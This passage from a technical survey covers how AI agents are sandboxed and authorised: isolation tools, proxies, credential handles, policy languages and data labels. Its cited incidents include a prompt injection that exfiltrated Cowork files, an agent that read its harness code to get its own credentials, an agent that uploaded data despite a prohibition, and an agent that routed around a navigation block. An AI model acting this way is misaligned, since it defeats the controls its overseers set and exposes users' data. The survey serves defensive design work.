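Wang and Zheng timed a trivial command on an ordinary Linux workstation. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds. With Docker, the best-known container tool, the command took roughly a quarter of a second in total, about 44 times as long as with Sandlock. An agent that ran 30 commands a minute, each in a fresh container, would spend about eight seconds of every minute waiting for containers to start. Docker also slowed a database server to about 76% of its normal throughput after start-up, while Sandlock made no measurable difference.

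How much gVisor slows an agent depends on what the agent is doing. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in a healthcare company, reports an overhead of 2–5 milliseconds for each new network connection and 20–40% for sequential file reads. Those agents waited 500–3,000 milliseconds for each model response, so the delay hardly mattered. A coding agent that builds a large program reads far more files, so gVisor would probably slow it more noticeably.

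Getting the right packages into place can take much longer than starting the sandbox. Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Readie*, started a container whose image was not yet on the machine. It took 17.4 seconds to become ready, of which 15.0 went on downloading and unpacking the layer that held the packages. A snapshot, which is a saved copy of a sandbox's memory after the packages have loaded, avoids most of this. In their measurements the time to restore one was roughly

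restore time = 0.32 s + 0.0031 s × (size in megabytes),

so a 32-megabyte snapshot takes about 0.42 seconds.

An agent's owner often can't prepare the right snapshot, because the agent decides what it needs as it goes. In 30.8% of the 6,833 sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined, the agent imported new packages after its first turn. Their system keeps a set of small snapshots that cover common combinations, clones the best match for each request and destroys the clone afterwards. Fast cloning also helps security, because starting each task in a clean sandbox takes less time. Builders who want speed may otherwise be tempted to keep one sandbox running for many tasks, which lets anything that a hostile task leaves behind reach the next one.

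The relative slowdown from stronger isolation also shrinks as tasks get heavier. Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), who work for the sandbox vendor Daytona, compared containers, hosted sandboxes and full cloud virtual machines in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. For a trivial command, the slowest option took up to 110 times as long to start as the fastest. When the task included copying a repository, patching it and running its tests, the virtual machine took only about 1.9 times as long as the hosted sandbox. Over a run of 150 actions, the slowest and fastest options differed by 19 seconds. That is negligible for someone running a single agent, but it would add about 5,300 hours of machine time for a company training a model on a million such runs.

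Compatibility may matter more than speed. gVisor has to reproduce the Linux kernel's behaviour, and build tools that depend on fine details of that behaviour can fail. MicroVMs need hardware virtualisation, which some rented servers don't offer. Sandlock needs a recent Linux kernel. It ran Python, Node and other common tools unmodified, but each tool first needed access to its temporary folders. On a Mac, Linux containers already run inside a Linux virtual machine, so code that escapes the container still has to escape the virtual machine.

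### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic isolates code differently in each of its three agent products, depending on whose machine is at risk and how much the user can judge.

In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts only for the session. The user's computer is not at risk, so the container is there to protect Anthropic's infrastructure and isolate customers from one another. The agent also can't do much, since it has no lasting workspace and no access to the user's files.

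Claude Code runs on the developer's machine. After approval fatigue set in, Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The agent may read files, may write only inside the project folder and has no network access by default. Because it can work within those limits without asking, permission prompts fell by 84%. This figure does not directly measure how many attacks the sandbox stops.

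One weakness of this design is that a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. An injected prompt or a careless approval can cause that process to run a command without sandboxing.

Protection can also start too late, as it did in three flaws where Claude Code processed a project's files before the user had agreed to trust the folder. A stronger sandbox for the agent's commands wouldn't have helped, because the harness processed the files during its own start-up, before the agent had done anything. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of complete mediation covers start-up for this reason. Anthropic now advises builders to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and accepting connections from the same machine with as much suspicion as a request from the internet.

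Claude Cowork, the product for office work, needed a limit that doesn't depend on the user's judgement. Its first version ran the whole agent in a full virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The only host files visible inside were the folder the user had chosen and Claude's settings folder. A compromised agent could ruin the files in those folders but reach nothing else, unless the user had added connectors to other services. Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, as read-write, or as read-write without permission to delete. A link inside a mounted folder can point to a file outside it, so the software must follow the link before checking whether the path is allowed. The virtual machine takes longer to start than the other two designs, and it hides the agent from the company's security software.

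### Where the harness should sit

If the harness runs inside the sandbox, the code it is supposed to control may be able to tamper with it. Running the harness outside the sandbox makes tampering harder, but any bug in the harness then exposes the host.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. Its first design kept the harness, the tools, the credentials and the code the model wrote on one machine. During an early test, the agent's short-lived GitHub access token expired. The harness was supposed to supply credentials, but the agent could read the harness's source code. It used the code to work out the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens for itself. No attacker was involved. Microsoft concluded that more checks inside the same environment wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent could inspect, modify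 or stop them.

Microsoft then split the system so that the harness runs in a trusted environment and the model's code and tools run in a separate microVM for each agent, connected to the harness through a narrow interface. Microsoft rejected containers because they share the host's kernel. The agent can install packages and start any process inside its microVM, but it no longer shares a file system with the harness. Tools in the microVM could no longer get credentials from their environment, so Microsoft had to build another way for them to log in. The split didn't guarantee complete mediation. Microsoft later found that an agent could still carry out an action blocked in one tool by using another channel that skipped the check.

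Anthropic made a similar change to Cowork, but for reliability. When the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, any failure during start-up left Cowork unusable. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and left code execution inside, so Claude can now respond when the virtual machine fails and help the user fix it. Anthropic also moved local tool servers to the host. They were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and tended to break when it was updated, and some needed to reach other programs on the host.

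Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, since the virtual machine still confines the code that Claude runs. That seems fair for code, but in the original design no component outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant an exception, a protection the change removed. The loop now handles model output and tool results on the user's own computer, so a bug in that handling could affect the host directly. Calls to local tool servers also take effect outside the virtual machine, and their safety depends on which servers the user or the company's administrator has installed.

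The harness probably belongs outside the sandbox that runs the agent's code. If an agent can rewrite its own controls, the rest of the design is pointless, whereas builders can manage the risk of a bug in the harness in the usual ways, such as keeping its interface with the sandbox small and confining the harness itself. Sandlock, for example, has a mode in which a running program gives up access to files and network ports it doesn't need.

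### Do mature tools hold while custom parts fail?

Anthropic's general lesson from its three products is that the standard parts (hypervisors, gVisor and system-call filters) held, while the parts it had built around them failed. Its most consequential incident came through a network proxy it had built itself. The lesson is plausible, because well-known isolation tools have withstood years of attacks that a new proxy hasn't faced. But the evidence is one company's account of its own products, and it can include only the failures that somebody noticed.

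Public records of security flaws partly support this. In the two years to May 2026, runc, the standard container engine, had four published escape-class flaws. Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, which are also mature, each had their first such flaws in 2026, though Firecracker may have had one earlier. The Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws of all kinds over the same two years, but nobody has worked out how many matter to a sandbox. Red Hat, which sells a Linux-based platform for running containers, tested one kernel flaw that had gone unnoticed for nine years. So mature tools do fail, and a failure can affect every product built on them.

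The same records show that security also depends on the people who build products from these tools. The developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor released fixes for the flaws in that two-year period on the day they announced them, but some products were slow to adopt the fixes. As of May 2026, Arrakis had stayed on one version of Cloud Hypervisor for more than 471 days while 12 newer releases came out, including one that fixed a critical flaw. The version of E2B that customers host themselves had used the same Firecracker build by default for 399 days. Daytona, which uses weaker container isolation, was up to date. Anthropic's claim is therefore more accurate with a condition: mature tools usually hold if someone keeps them updated and leaves their protections on.

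### Choosing and layering isolation

In 2026 tests, capable models could escape weakly configured containers. Schneier (2026) reported in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that such models could also escape an off-the-shelf virtual machine.

How well a container or virtual machine protects the host depends on how it is built. A general-purpose virtual machine emulates many devices to run almost any software, and each emulated device is host code that the guest can attack. An agent that runs tests doesn't need a display or old hardware support, so the builder should leave them out. For an agent that works unattended on code from strangers, a minimal, promptly updated microVM is the best default. Wang and Zheng also recommend microVMs where hostile customers share a machine, even though they built a lighter tool. An operating-system sandbox makes more sense when a developer is present, the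 commands are short and the machine holds little that an attacker would want.

Any single isolation layer may fail, so builders often combine several, which helps most when the layers have different weaknesses. If two layers each fail against one attack in 100 and their failures are independent, both fail against one in 10,000. But if both depend on the same kernel, one kernel flaw can defeat them together, and both may fail against close to one attack in 100.

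Red Hat demonstrated this in July 2026 with three copies of a coding agent. The first ran in a microVM with no limits on its network traffic. The second ran in an ordinary container with OpenShell, an NVIDIA sandbox that restricts files, system calls and network destinations. The third ran with OpenShell inside a microVM. Red Hat's fuller account describes two attacks tried on each copy. In one, a command tried to send the agent's secrets to an outside server. The other used the nine-year-old kernel flaw to alter data that other containers on the machine relied on.

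| Attack | MicroVM only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending secrets out | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
| Kernel flaw | Blocked | Succeeded | Blocked |

Red Hat sells the microVM product, and it chose two attacks that each matched one layer's known weakness. The test therefore illustrates the argument but doesn't show how often combining the layers would stop attacks in general. Red Hat also ran the commands directly instead of trying to trick the model, which was sensible because it wanted to see what happens once the model has failed.

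The combined design also has a gap, because OpenShell's network check ran inside the microVM, on the same guest kernel as the agent. If an attacker had exploited a different flaw in that kernel, the host would have stayed safe, but the attacker might have been able to disable the check and send the secrets out. The network check is safer outside the guest. Anthropic took account of this in Cowork, where two of the six main isolation mechanisms sit outside the guest kernel and would keep working even if an agent took full control of the virtual machine.

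*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) takes the idea further with a microVM that has no network card. The guest can communicate only through a few channels controlled by a program on the host, which checks each outgoing connection. The agent's changes to the project leave the microVM as a patch, which the host applies only after a decision on each file. The system is an early version and still lacks a standard Firecracker protection, a wrapper that confines the virtual machine monitor itself.

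### What perfect confinement leaves open

Even if none of these layers had a bug, an agent could do harm through access its owner granted on purpose. Ghosh states that Tracekit Box controls which servers an agent may contact but doesn't evaluate what the agent sends them. An approved server that fetches content for its callers may pass the project's data to a destination the owner never approved.

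Splitting a task into separately confined stages reduces the risk of leaking private data but doesn't eliminate it. Sandlock can run one stage that reads private files but has no network access, and another that has network access but can't open those files. The first stage passes its results to the second through a pipe. Wang and Zheng point out that Sandlock limits what each stage can do but not what goes through the pipe, so a compromised first stage can put private data in its output and the second can send it over the network.

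The same weakness applies to files. Cowork's virtual machine can keep an agent out of every folder except the one the user selected, but an agent with permission to edit that folder can still overwrite the only copy of a report there.

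## How can an agent use other systems without holding the keys?

The coding agent in the bug-fix example has to reach servers outside its sandbox to install a package and push a branch. The code host accepts the push only with a valid credential. The builder must therefore control where the agent's traffic can go and what it is authorized to do there.

### From default denial to inspecting proxies

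Egress control starts with default denial, meaning nothing leaves the sandbox unless a rule permits it. An early failure of the Azure SRE Agent shows why. Microsoft asked the agent to interpret a screenshot attached to an alert. The agent had no tool for viewing images, so it uploaded the screenshot to a free text-reading service it found on the public internet and read back the text. The screenshot was only a test image, but the agent could have sent customer data to the same unvetted company. Its prompt prohibited the upload, but the network did not block it, as it would have under default denial.

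An agent that has to install packages needs some network access, so builders usually add an allowlist of approved destinations. The sandbox's traffic goes through a proxy, a program that relays connections to destinations on the list and blocks all others. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so a simple proxy can identify the server the agent is contacting but not the function it is using or the data it is sending.

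An inspecting proxy decrypts each request, checks it and encrypts it again before passing it on. This lets it enforce much finer rules, such as allowing downloads from a server but not uploads. It can also read everything that passes through it, including passwords, so it is a sensitive part of the trusted computing base (TCB).

### How files left Claude Cowork through an approved domain

Checking where an agent sends data doesn't guarantee that the data stays out of an attacker's hands, as a flaw that an outsider reported to Anthropic shows. Claude Cowork's allowlist included api.anthropic.com because the product has to call Anthropic's servers to work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an API key, a string that identifies an account to a service, for the attacker's account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded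 them through Anthropic's file-storage function with the attacker's key. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was approved, and the files ended up in the attacker's Anthropic account.

Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine. That protection worked, but the attacker didn't need to steal a credential. An API key also determines whose account a request affects, so the attacker could supply a key and use an approved service to collect the files.

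Anthropic now recommends treating each allowlist entry as a grant of capability, because approving a domain approves every function that the agent can reach there. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, and approving api.anthropic.com had meant approving uploads to any Anthropic account. Similarly, access to OpenAI's package mirror in July 2026 gave agents more than package downloads. The capabilities granted can also expand after approval. Microsoft found that an MCP server could quietly expand what it offered, and that the protocol had no way to detect the change.

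Anthropic fixed the flaw with an inspecting proxy inside the virtual machine. Each virtual machine has its own session token, and the proxy passes a request to Anthropic's servers only if it carries that token, so a request with the attacker's key is rejected. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch content for the agent, since the virtual machine's network rules don't apply to those servers. Anthropic couldn't put the check on its own servers because they can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

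This proxy, like OpenShell's network check in Red Hat's test, would be safer outside the guest. A proxy on the user's computer could presumably recognise the same traffic. The fix also covers only one service. A public code host on an allowlist has the same weakness, because an attacker can open an account there and plant that account's token in a README.

### Pushing a branch without a token

The easiest way to let the agent push its branch is to put an access token in the sandbox. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, warns that anyone who gets hold of an ordinary token or API key can use it, because the service doesn't check who is presenting it. People also leave these credentials unprotected in configuration files and logs. An allowlist is little help, because the agent often needs to reach the same places where a thief would use a stolen token, such as GitHub.

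Some hosted runtimes leave credentials within reach of the agent's code and try to limit the damage if they are stolen. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* describes a service that runs each session in its own microVM, where any code can obtain the agent's AWS credentials by calling a local address. AWS therefore tells customers to give those credentials only the permissions the agent needs, which reduces what a thief can do with them but doesn't prevent the theft.

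Microsoft adopted a stricter rule, under which the sandbox can use credentials but never holds them. When the coding agent pushes its branch, git works unmodified and requests a credential as usual. It receives an opaque handle, which stands for a credential but is useless by itself, and sends the handle in place of the token. The request must pass through an egress proxy, which runs outside the microVM and makes four checks.

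| Check | What the handle allows here | What the proxy refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The `git push` now running | Use later in the session |
| Destination | The repository with the date bug | Another repository, or a public page on the same site |
| Operation | Pushing one branch | Changing the repository's settings |
| Single use | One request | A second request with the same handle |

If the request passes all four, the proxy replaces the handle with a short-lived credential and forwards the push. The real credential never enters the microVM, so it can't end up in a file, a log or the model's prompt there.

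Because the sandbox holds handles instead of tokens, a malicious package cannot find a token there, and an injected instruction cannot make the agent send one to an attacker. Either attack could still expose a handle, but only the proxy can turn a handle into a credential, and it does so only for the approved push.

The design also addresses the failure in which the Azure agent obtained its own GitHub credential. The agent had used a login method in which a program displays a code and a person enters it on a website. When the researcher completed the login, the agent received an access token and a refresh token, which it could exchange for new access tokens when old ones expired. This replaced the short-lived credential chosen by the harness with one the agent could renew itself. Now the proxy obtains and renews credentials, so the agent doesn't have to deal with expired tokens.

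An agent could still ask a person for a login. NIST warns that agents can misuse an MCP feature that lets them request more information from the user, and the protocol's specification advises against using it for sensitive information. Microsoft explains how its proxy handles the credentials it issues, but not what happens to a request that carries a valid token from somewhere else. The Cowork flaw suggests that a safe proxy should add the right credential and reject requests that carry any other.

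The agent can still misuse a push it is allowed to make. It could push a faulty fix or copy a customer's record into the branch, and the proxy would supply the credential. A hostile program in the microVM might also intercept the handle while git is running and use it first to push something else, but only to the same branch.

The proxy is an attractive target because it can obtain credentials for every system the agent uses, so it should be out of the agent's reach. NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model*, which describes a design for running agents inside companies, allows for a credential proxy hosted so that an attacker with full control of the agent's virtual machine still can't get the secrets.

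### Secrets that arrive as data

In another Azure failure, a customer had left a credential in a code repository. While investigating a problem, the agent found the credential, repeated it in its report, and saved it to its memory with a reminder not to use it. Companies replace their credentials from time to time and after leaks, and nobody would have thought to check the report or the agent's memory for copies.

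A credential proxy wouldn't have prevented this. It protects the credentials the runtime uses to log in, but this one was ordinary text in a file the agent was allowed to read. Secrets can also appear in the output of a legitimate command, for example when the agent asks a cloud service for a database's settings and the reply includes the password.

Microsoft is testing a separate check for these cases that removes sensitive values from tool output before the model sees them. The check has to run before the text enters the prompt, because the model may later repeat the secret in its notes or pass it to helper agents, and telling the model to ignore the secret can't undo that.

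This check can remove only the secrets it recognises. Many access tokens have a distinctive format, but a password in the middle of a sentence may look like any other word. Removing a secret from the model's prompt also doesn't remove it from the sandbox, so a script the agent runs can still open the original file and use the secret, unless the egress proxy blocks the connection or rejects the credential. Once an agent has found an exposed secret, the safest response is usually for the secret's owner to replace it.

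### When a whole team shares one agent

Companies also run agents that a whole team shares. Suppose an intern may read the repository but not change it, and the shared coding agent may push branches. The intern asks the agent for a change and the agent pushes it. The code host would have rejected the push from the intern, but accepts it from the agent because the agent has permission. The agent has become a confused deputy, and a credential proxy that checks only the agent's permissions won't prevent this.

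The damage can also come later, through shared memory. The intern might tell the agent that failures in the payment tests are harmless. If the agent stores this for everyone, it may ignore a real failure when an administrator asks it to prepare a release the following week. The same can happen with other shared settings, such as connections to outside services. The agent can't reliably remember which user was allowed to influence which setting.

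Microsoft's remedy is to build a different environment for each caller before the model starts work. Readers can watch the agent but not direct it. Ordinary users can give it tasks but can't change its shared behaviour. Operators can manage the shared settings, but only administrators can approve high-privilege actions. The caller's role determines which tools the agent has, which memory it can read or write, and which credentials the proxy will supply.

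The rule behind this is that the environment may narrow the caller's authority, but the agent may never widen it. If *U* is the set of actions the caller may perform and *E* is the set the environment permits for the task, the agent may perform only the actions in both:

allowed actions = *U* ∩ *E*.

For the intern, *U* contains only reading, so the agent can't push even if *E* includes pushing. For an administrator who may do anything, the agent can do exactly what is in *E*. Giving the agent a new tool can enlarge *E*, but it never lets the intern do anything outside *U*.

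AWS recommends a coarser version, in which the agent has no more privileges than its least-privileged caller. If an intern with read-only access and an administrator share one agent with one set of credentials, the agent has to be read-only for both. To give the administrator more access, the builder needs separate agents or separate credentials for each caller.

The rule also depends on knowing who is calling. AgentCore doesn't enforce which user a session belongs to, so the customer's software has to keep track. One of AgentCore's login options accepts a user's name as plain text without verifying it with an identity provider. If the software copies that name from what the caller typed, the intern can claim to be an administrator. AWS recommends a signed token for production use, which the service can verify.

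### Extension of the user, or a principal of its own?

Microsoft's agent can start an investigation without a caller when a deployment fails, and the rule above doesn't determine whose authority it should have in that case. This is part of a wider dispute about agent identity. An agent can act as an extension of its user, with some of the user's permissions, or as a separate principal, an entity that can hold its own permissions and answer for its own actions. Anthropic leaves the question open and suggests that the answer may be a mixture of the two.

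NVIDIA favours treating the agent as an extension of the user. In its design, an agent has a subset of the user's permissions and is explicitly not a separate authority. This fits the rule against widening access, since an intern can't gain extra permissions through an agent that has no authority of its own.

The crudest way to give an agent access to other systems is to let it log in as the user, which NIST strongly opposes. If the code host's records show only the developer's name, nobody can tell whether the developer or the agent pushed the branch. The company loses non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something so that they can't credibly deny it. This matters particularly for payments and health records. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of whoever operates it.

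These positions are closer than they sound. NVIDIA also registers each agent and gives it its own short-lived credentials, along with a record of the task, the permitted tools and how long the permission lasts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats an agent as neither fully autonomous nor a passive extension of its user. An agent can have its own identity while using delegated authority, so there are at least three possible arrangements.

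| Arrangement | What the code host can record | How to stop the agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent logs in as the developer | The developer's name | Cancel the login, which may lock out the developer too | The agent's actions look like the developer's |
| The agent has its own name and borrows the developer's authority | Both names | Cancel the agent's token or the developer's authority | Every service has to handle both identities |
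| The agent has its own name and its own authority | The agent's name | Cancel the agent's credentials; removing the developer changes nothing | Callers may borrow its authority, and it may outlast its owner |

When a person has asked for the work, it seems best for the agent to borrow that person's authority but act under its own name. Cowork does something similar by giving each virtual machine a token with reduced permissions for one session, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own access. An agent that starts work unprompted probably needs some authority of its own, since otherwise it would stop working when the employee who set it up left the company. That authority should be limited, and a named person should remain responsible for it. AWS advises keeping the credentials an agent uses on someone's behalf separate from those it uses independently.

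Revoking an agent's access is harder than revoking a departing employee's. Surapani and colleagues list many events that should trigger revocation, including the end of a task, a change of model, a leaked credential and a suspected prompt injection. They recommend being able to suspend or retire an agent's identity without deleting it, because investigators will still need the records attached to it.

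The format of the credential affects how quickly revocation works. Many services check a token's signature and expiry time without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. If an agent gets a 60-minute token and its owner revokes access after 10 minutes, the token may keep working for another 50. With a five-minute token, the delay is at most five minutes. Microsoft's proxy should be faster because it can refuse the next request, but it can't undo a push that the code host has already accepted.

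Accountability also requires knowing which task the developer authorised. A record that the coding agent pushed a branch for a particular developer doesn't show this, so an attribution gap can remain. NVIDIA's record of each delegated task could close the gap if the company can match every action to one of those records. It can't do this for agents that nobody registered, which Surapani and colleagues call shadow agents. They point out that the systems these agents use may receive only a generic key.

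### What the standards can express

Much of the technology for this already exists. OAuth, a widely used standard that MCP relies on, lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. SPIFFE gives a running program a cryptographic identity, so a service can verify which program is calling. With both, a code host could check which agent is making a request and whether the developer has given that agent access.

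Newer OAuth extensions address particular weaknesses. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession requires the caller to prove that it holds a secret key matching the token, so a stolen token is useless by itself. This helps less if the key is also in the sandbox, where a thief can take both. Rich Authorization Requests can specify a permission as narrow as pushing to one branch, whereas an ordinary OAuth permission might cover every repository. Transaction Tokens are meant to keep track of permissions as one program or agent calls another.

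NIST is still working out how to combine these pieces. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) sought public comment in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Their questions included what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how to apply least privilege when nobody can predict what the agent will need, and how to decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources. They received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse, but these cover tokens generally.

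The agent project has not yet produced its planned guide with worked examples. On its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, lists it as still soliciting comments. (The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, to mean AI.) According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the official Doug Cossa said in August that the US government itself had no unified system for identifying agents across its agencies.

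NIST's project starts with agents inside companies, where one organisation can control both the agent and the systems it uses. It leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, which are harder to identify because a shop or bank may not be able to tell a customer from an agent using the customer's password. The FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, is exploring credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but this work is at an early stage. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords with their agents unless the secure method is also easy.

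Even with a complete set of identity standards, an agent's permissions could still be broader than its task. Surapani and colleagues find no widely adopted way to express the purpose a person approved so that an outside service can enforce it. A token can authorize an agent to push a particular branch to the code host on a developer's behalf, but there is no standard way to add that the branch should contain only a fix for empty date fields.

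## Who decides what an agent may do with a task's data and tools?

The rule for shared agents relies on *E*, the set of actions that the environment permits for a task, and someone has to determine *E* for each task. For the bug fix, the only action *E* should allow at the code host is pushing one branch, but the developer typed only a sentence about empty date fields.

This problem is easier to solve on phones. Android's designers defined a fixed list of permissions, each app's developer picks the ones the app needs, and the user can see them when installing it. This works because an app does much the same thing every day, and an analyst can read its code to find out why it needs a permission. An agent has no such developer and no fixed program, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out. It acts on a request in ordinary language, and the next request may be quite different. A list drawn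 up at installation would have to cover every task anyone might give the agent, so most of the permissions would be unnecessary on any given day. Surapani and colleagues therefore want the runtime to authorise each tool call separately instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start. The runtime would still need a policy for making those decisions.

### The smallest policy for one comment

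An agent asked to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is finished needs very little access. The policy below follows the style of Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services. Each Cedar rule permits or forbids an action by a principal on a resource, with optional conditions (*AutoCedar*, 2026).

```
permit (this session, view, issue 745)
permit (this session, comment, issue 745) when comments so far = 0
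```

The monitor blocks everything else, including other issues, the project's settings and any other site where the user is logged in. The condition in the second rule stops the agent from posting repeatedly. Neither rule limits what the comment contains, so a hijacked agent could still post something embarrassing or secret in its one comment.

Now the user asks the same agent to summarise issue 745. This seems to need less access than before, because the agent only has to read the issue. The narrowest change is to delete the second rule. If the runtime adds permissions as requests arrive but never removes any, the agent may read a planted instruction in the issue while it still has permission to comment.

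The case is harder when the agent discovers that issue 745 depends on another issue and decides to summarise both. A helpful assistant would do that, but the reason for widening the policy now comes from text that an outsider may have written. Clearing the agent's context and working out a new policy from the user's words alone is safe, but the agent forgets what it has learned. Christodorescu and colleagues would prefer policy languages in which a program can calculate how a new rule changes the agent's total access. Text from outside should never be able to widen the policy by itself. In this case, a reasonable policy might let the agent read linked issues in the same project and require the user's consent for anything further away.

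### Why nobody can fully check the translation

Writing two rules by hand is easy, but nobody will do it for every request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes automatic translation from the natural-language source, *N*, to a formal policy, *P*. The translation is correct if, for every state *s* that the system can reach and every action *a*,

*N* permits *a* in *s* if and only if *P* permits *a* in *s*.

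A program can work out the right-hand side, but working out the left-hand side requires interpreting English. For example, if a user asks an agent to comment that the work is done, some teams would expect the agent to close the issue too, and others would be annoyed if it did. Any procedure that compares *N* with *P* has to resolve such ambiguities, and it will sometimes get them wrong, whether it uses a person or a model. Testing more cases doesn't remove the difficulty, because each test needs the same kind of judgement about what the user meant.

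The paper proposes three ways to get closer, all of which are open research problems. Builders can define terms such as "sensitive" or "trusted site" in advance, since requests rarely define them. They can restrict the form of the request or the policy until a comparison becomes reliable. They can also look for translators with a known limit on how far *P* may depart from *N*.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a model that writes Cedar policies from an agent's instructions, its tool definitions and written company rules, while critics send back faulty drafts. A validator can use a schema of the existing actions and resources to reject a rule about an action that doesn't exist, but it can't reject a well-formed rule that is too permissive. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers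 and found that every enforcement mechanism in them assumes an honest policy author and leaves policy mistakes unaddressed.

A model can choose from prewritten policies more easily than it can write its own. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng et al., 2025) describes a sandbox for agents that operate a web browser. A website's developers, or another trusted party, write a set of small policies such as "view shopping cart" and "buy if the total is at most *x*". A model reads the user's request, picks the fewest policies that cover it and fills in the value of *x*. The model sees no web content at this stage, so an instruction planted in a page can't influence its choice. The user then confirms the selection.

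Across 209 shopping, travel and software tasks, GPT-5.1 picked exactly the right policies 96% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 98% and Claude Opus 4.5 99%. On the 32 shopping tasks that also needed values, the models got both policies and values right 81% to 97% of the time. One model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart, some granted more than the task needed, and others left out a necessary step. An omission only blocks the task, but an excess permission may go unnoticed until someone exploits it. The researchers had rewritten the tasks to make them clear and specific, so vaguer requests from real users would probably produce more errors.

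Stating the limits in the prompt can reduce an agent's unrequested actions, but it does not block them. In one benchmark that Rashidi reviews, removing the sentence that stated the authorised scope raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. The agent's permissions allowed all of those extra actions.

### Clicks, web requests and the right level for a rule

A monitor can't enforce even a perfect policy if it can't tell which action the agent is taking. A browser agent acts by clicking and typing, and a click at position (246, 1023) may open an email on one page and delete it on another. A rule that allows clicks at that position can't allow one action and block the other. Computer scientists use the term "semantic gap" for this mismatch between what a policy means and what the monitor can observe.

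Meng and colleagues describe an attack on ChatGPT Operator in which a planted GitHub issue sent the agent to collect the user's private email address from Hacker News. When the researchers tried to defend against this by forbidding another browser agent to navigate to Hacker News, the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked on the result.

Lists of forbidden shell commands have the same weakness, because there are too many ways to write a command that has the same effect. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a tool that uses a model to generate ways around such lists and then tests them. Of 1,709 real lists collected from GitHub, between 69.0% and 98.6% proved fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

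ceLLMate moves the check to the web requests that the browser sends to a site's server. However the agent gets there, adding a login key to a GitLab account requires one particular kind of request to one particular address. A file called an agent sitemap matches each kind of request to a meaning, such as "view cart" or "place order", so that policies can use those names. Meng and colleagues built one for 51 GitLab operations, working from the list of addresses in GitLab's own code.

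ceLLMate's enforcement was tested on the assumption that an attacker had already taken full control of the agent. Twelve scripts directly attempted the attacker's goals, such as creating an access token or deleting a project, under the policy for commenting on an issue. ceLLMate blocked all 12. In a separate test, pages took 7–15% longer to load, a negligible delay compared with the time a model takes to respond.

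That is strong evidence only that ceLLMate blocks what a policy forbids, since every script attempted something forbidden. ceLLMate doesn't examine the text of a permitted comment or track whether something the agent read influenced a request. It can't yet interpret WebSocket traffic, which many sites use for live updates. Someone also has to write and maintain a sitemap for each site, and wherever the sitemap is incomplete or wrong, the user is no better protected than before.

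### Permissions that go stale

A correct policy can still allow a forbidden action if it is checked against outdated data. Suppose the user lets an agent spend at most $50 on Amazon. ceLLMate reads the total from the checkout page because the order request doesn't contain it. If the agent increases the quantity and places the order before the page updates, ceLLMate checks the old total and could allow an order over $50. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

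ceLLMate's remedy is to make each action wait until the effects of the previous one have settled. A small proxy slows the agent down for this purpose, but a full guarantee needs help from the website, which can disable the order button until the new total appears. A spending limit also needs a memory. Without one, the agent could buy two carts at $49 each and spend $98 under a $50 limit, so ceLLMate can count requests and allow only one purchase.

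Other agents have the same problem when files and web pages change after the agents have looked at them. *Mind the Gap*, a paper that Rashidi reviews, tested 66 tasks and reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8% by rewriting prompts, monitoring for changes and fusing tools. Fusing is the most promising of these in principle, because it combines the check and the action in a single call, so nothing can change between them. Sandlock similarly copies a network address once and connects to that copy.

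An agent can keep permissions it no longer needs. Rashidi describes the general fault as authorisation that is "checked once and trusted forever". One system in the survey, PORTICO, issues permissions that expire and withdraws them as soon as a subtask ends. Under that rule, the agent in the GitLab example would lose its permission to comment once it had commented, before the user asked for a summary.

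### Following the data with labels

The policies described so far decide whether an agent may use a tool. Under information-flow control, that decision also depends on what the agent has read. Data carries labels, which the runtime passes on whenever data is combined. The monitor compares these labels with the destination before any data leaves.

The difficulty lies in passing labels through a language model. An ordinary program that adds two numbers shows exactly which inputs affected the result. A model mixes everything in its prompt, and with current methods nobody can reliably tell which parts shaped a given sentence. The safe assumption is that all of them did:

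L(output) = L(input 1) ∪ … ∪ L(input n).

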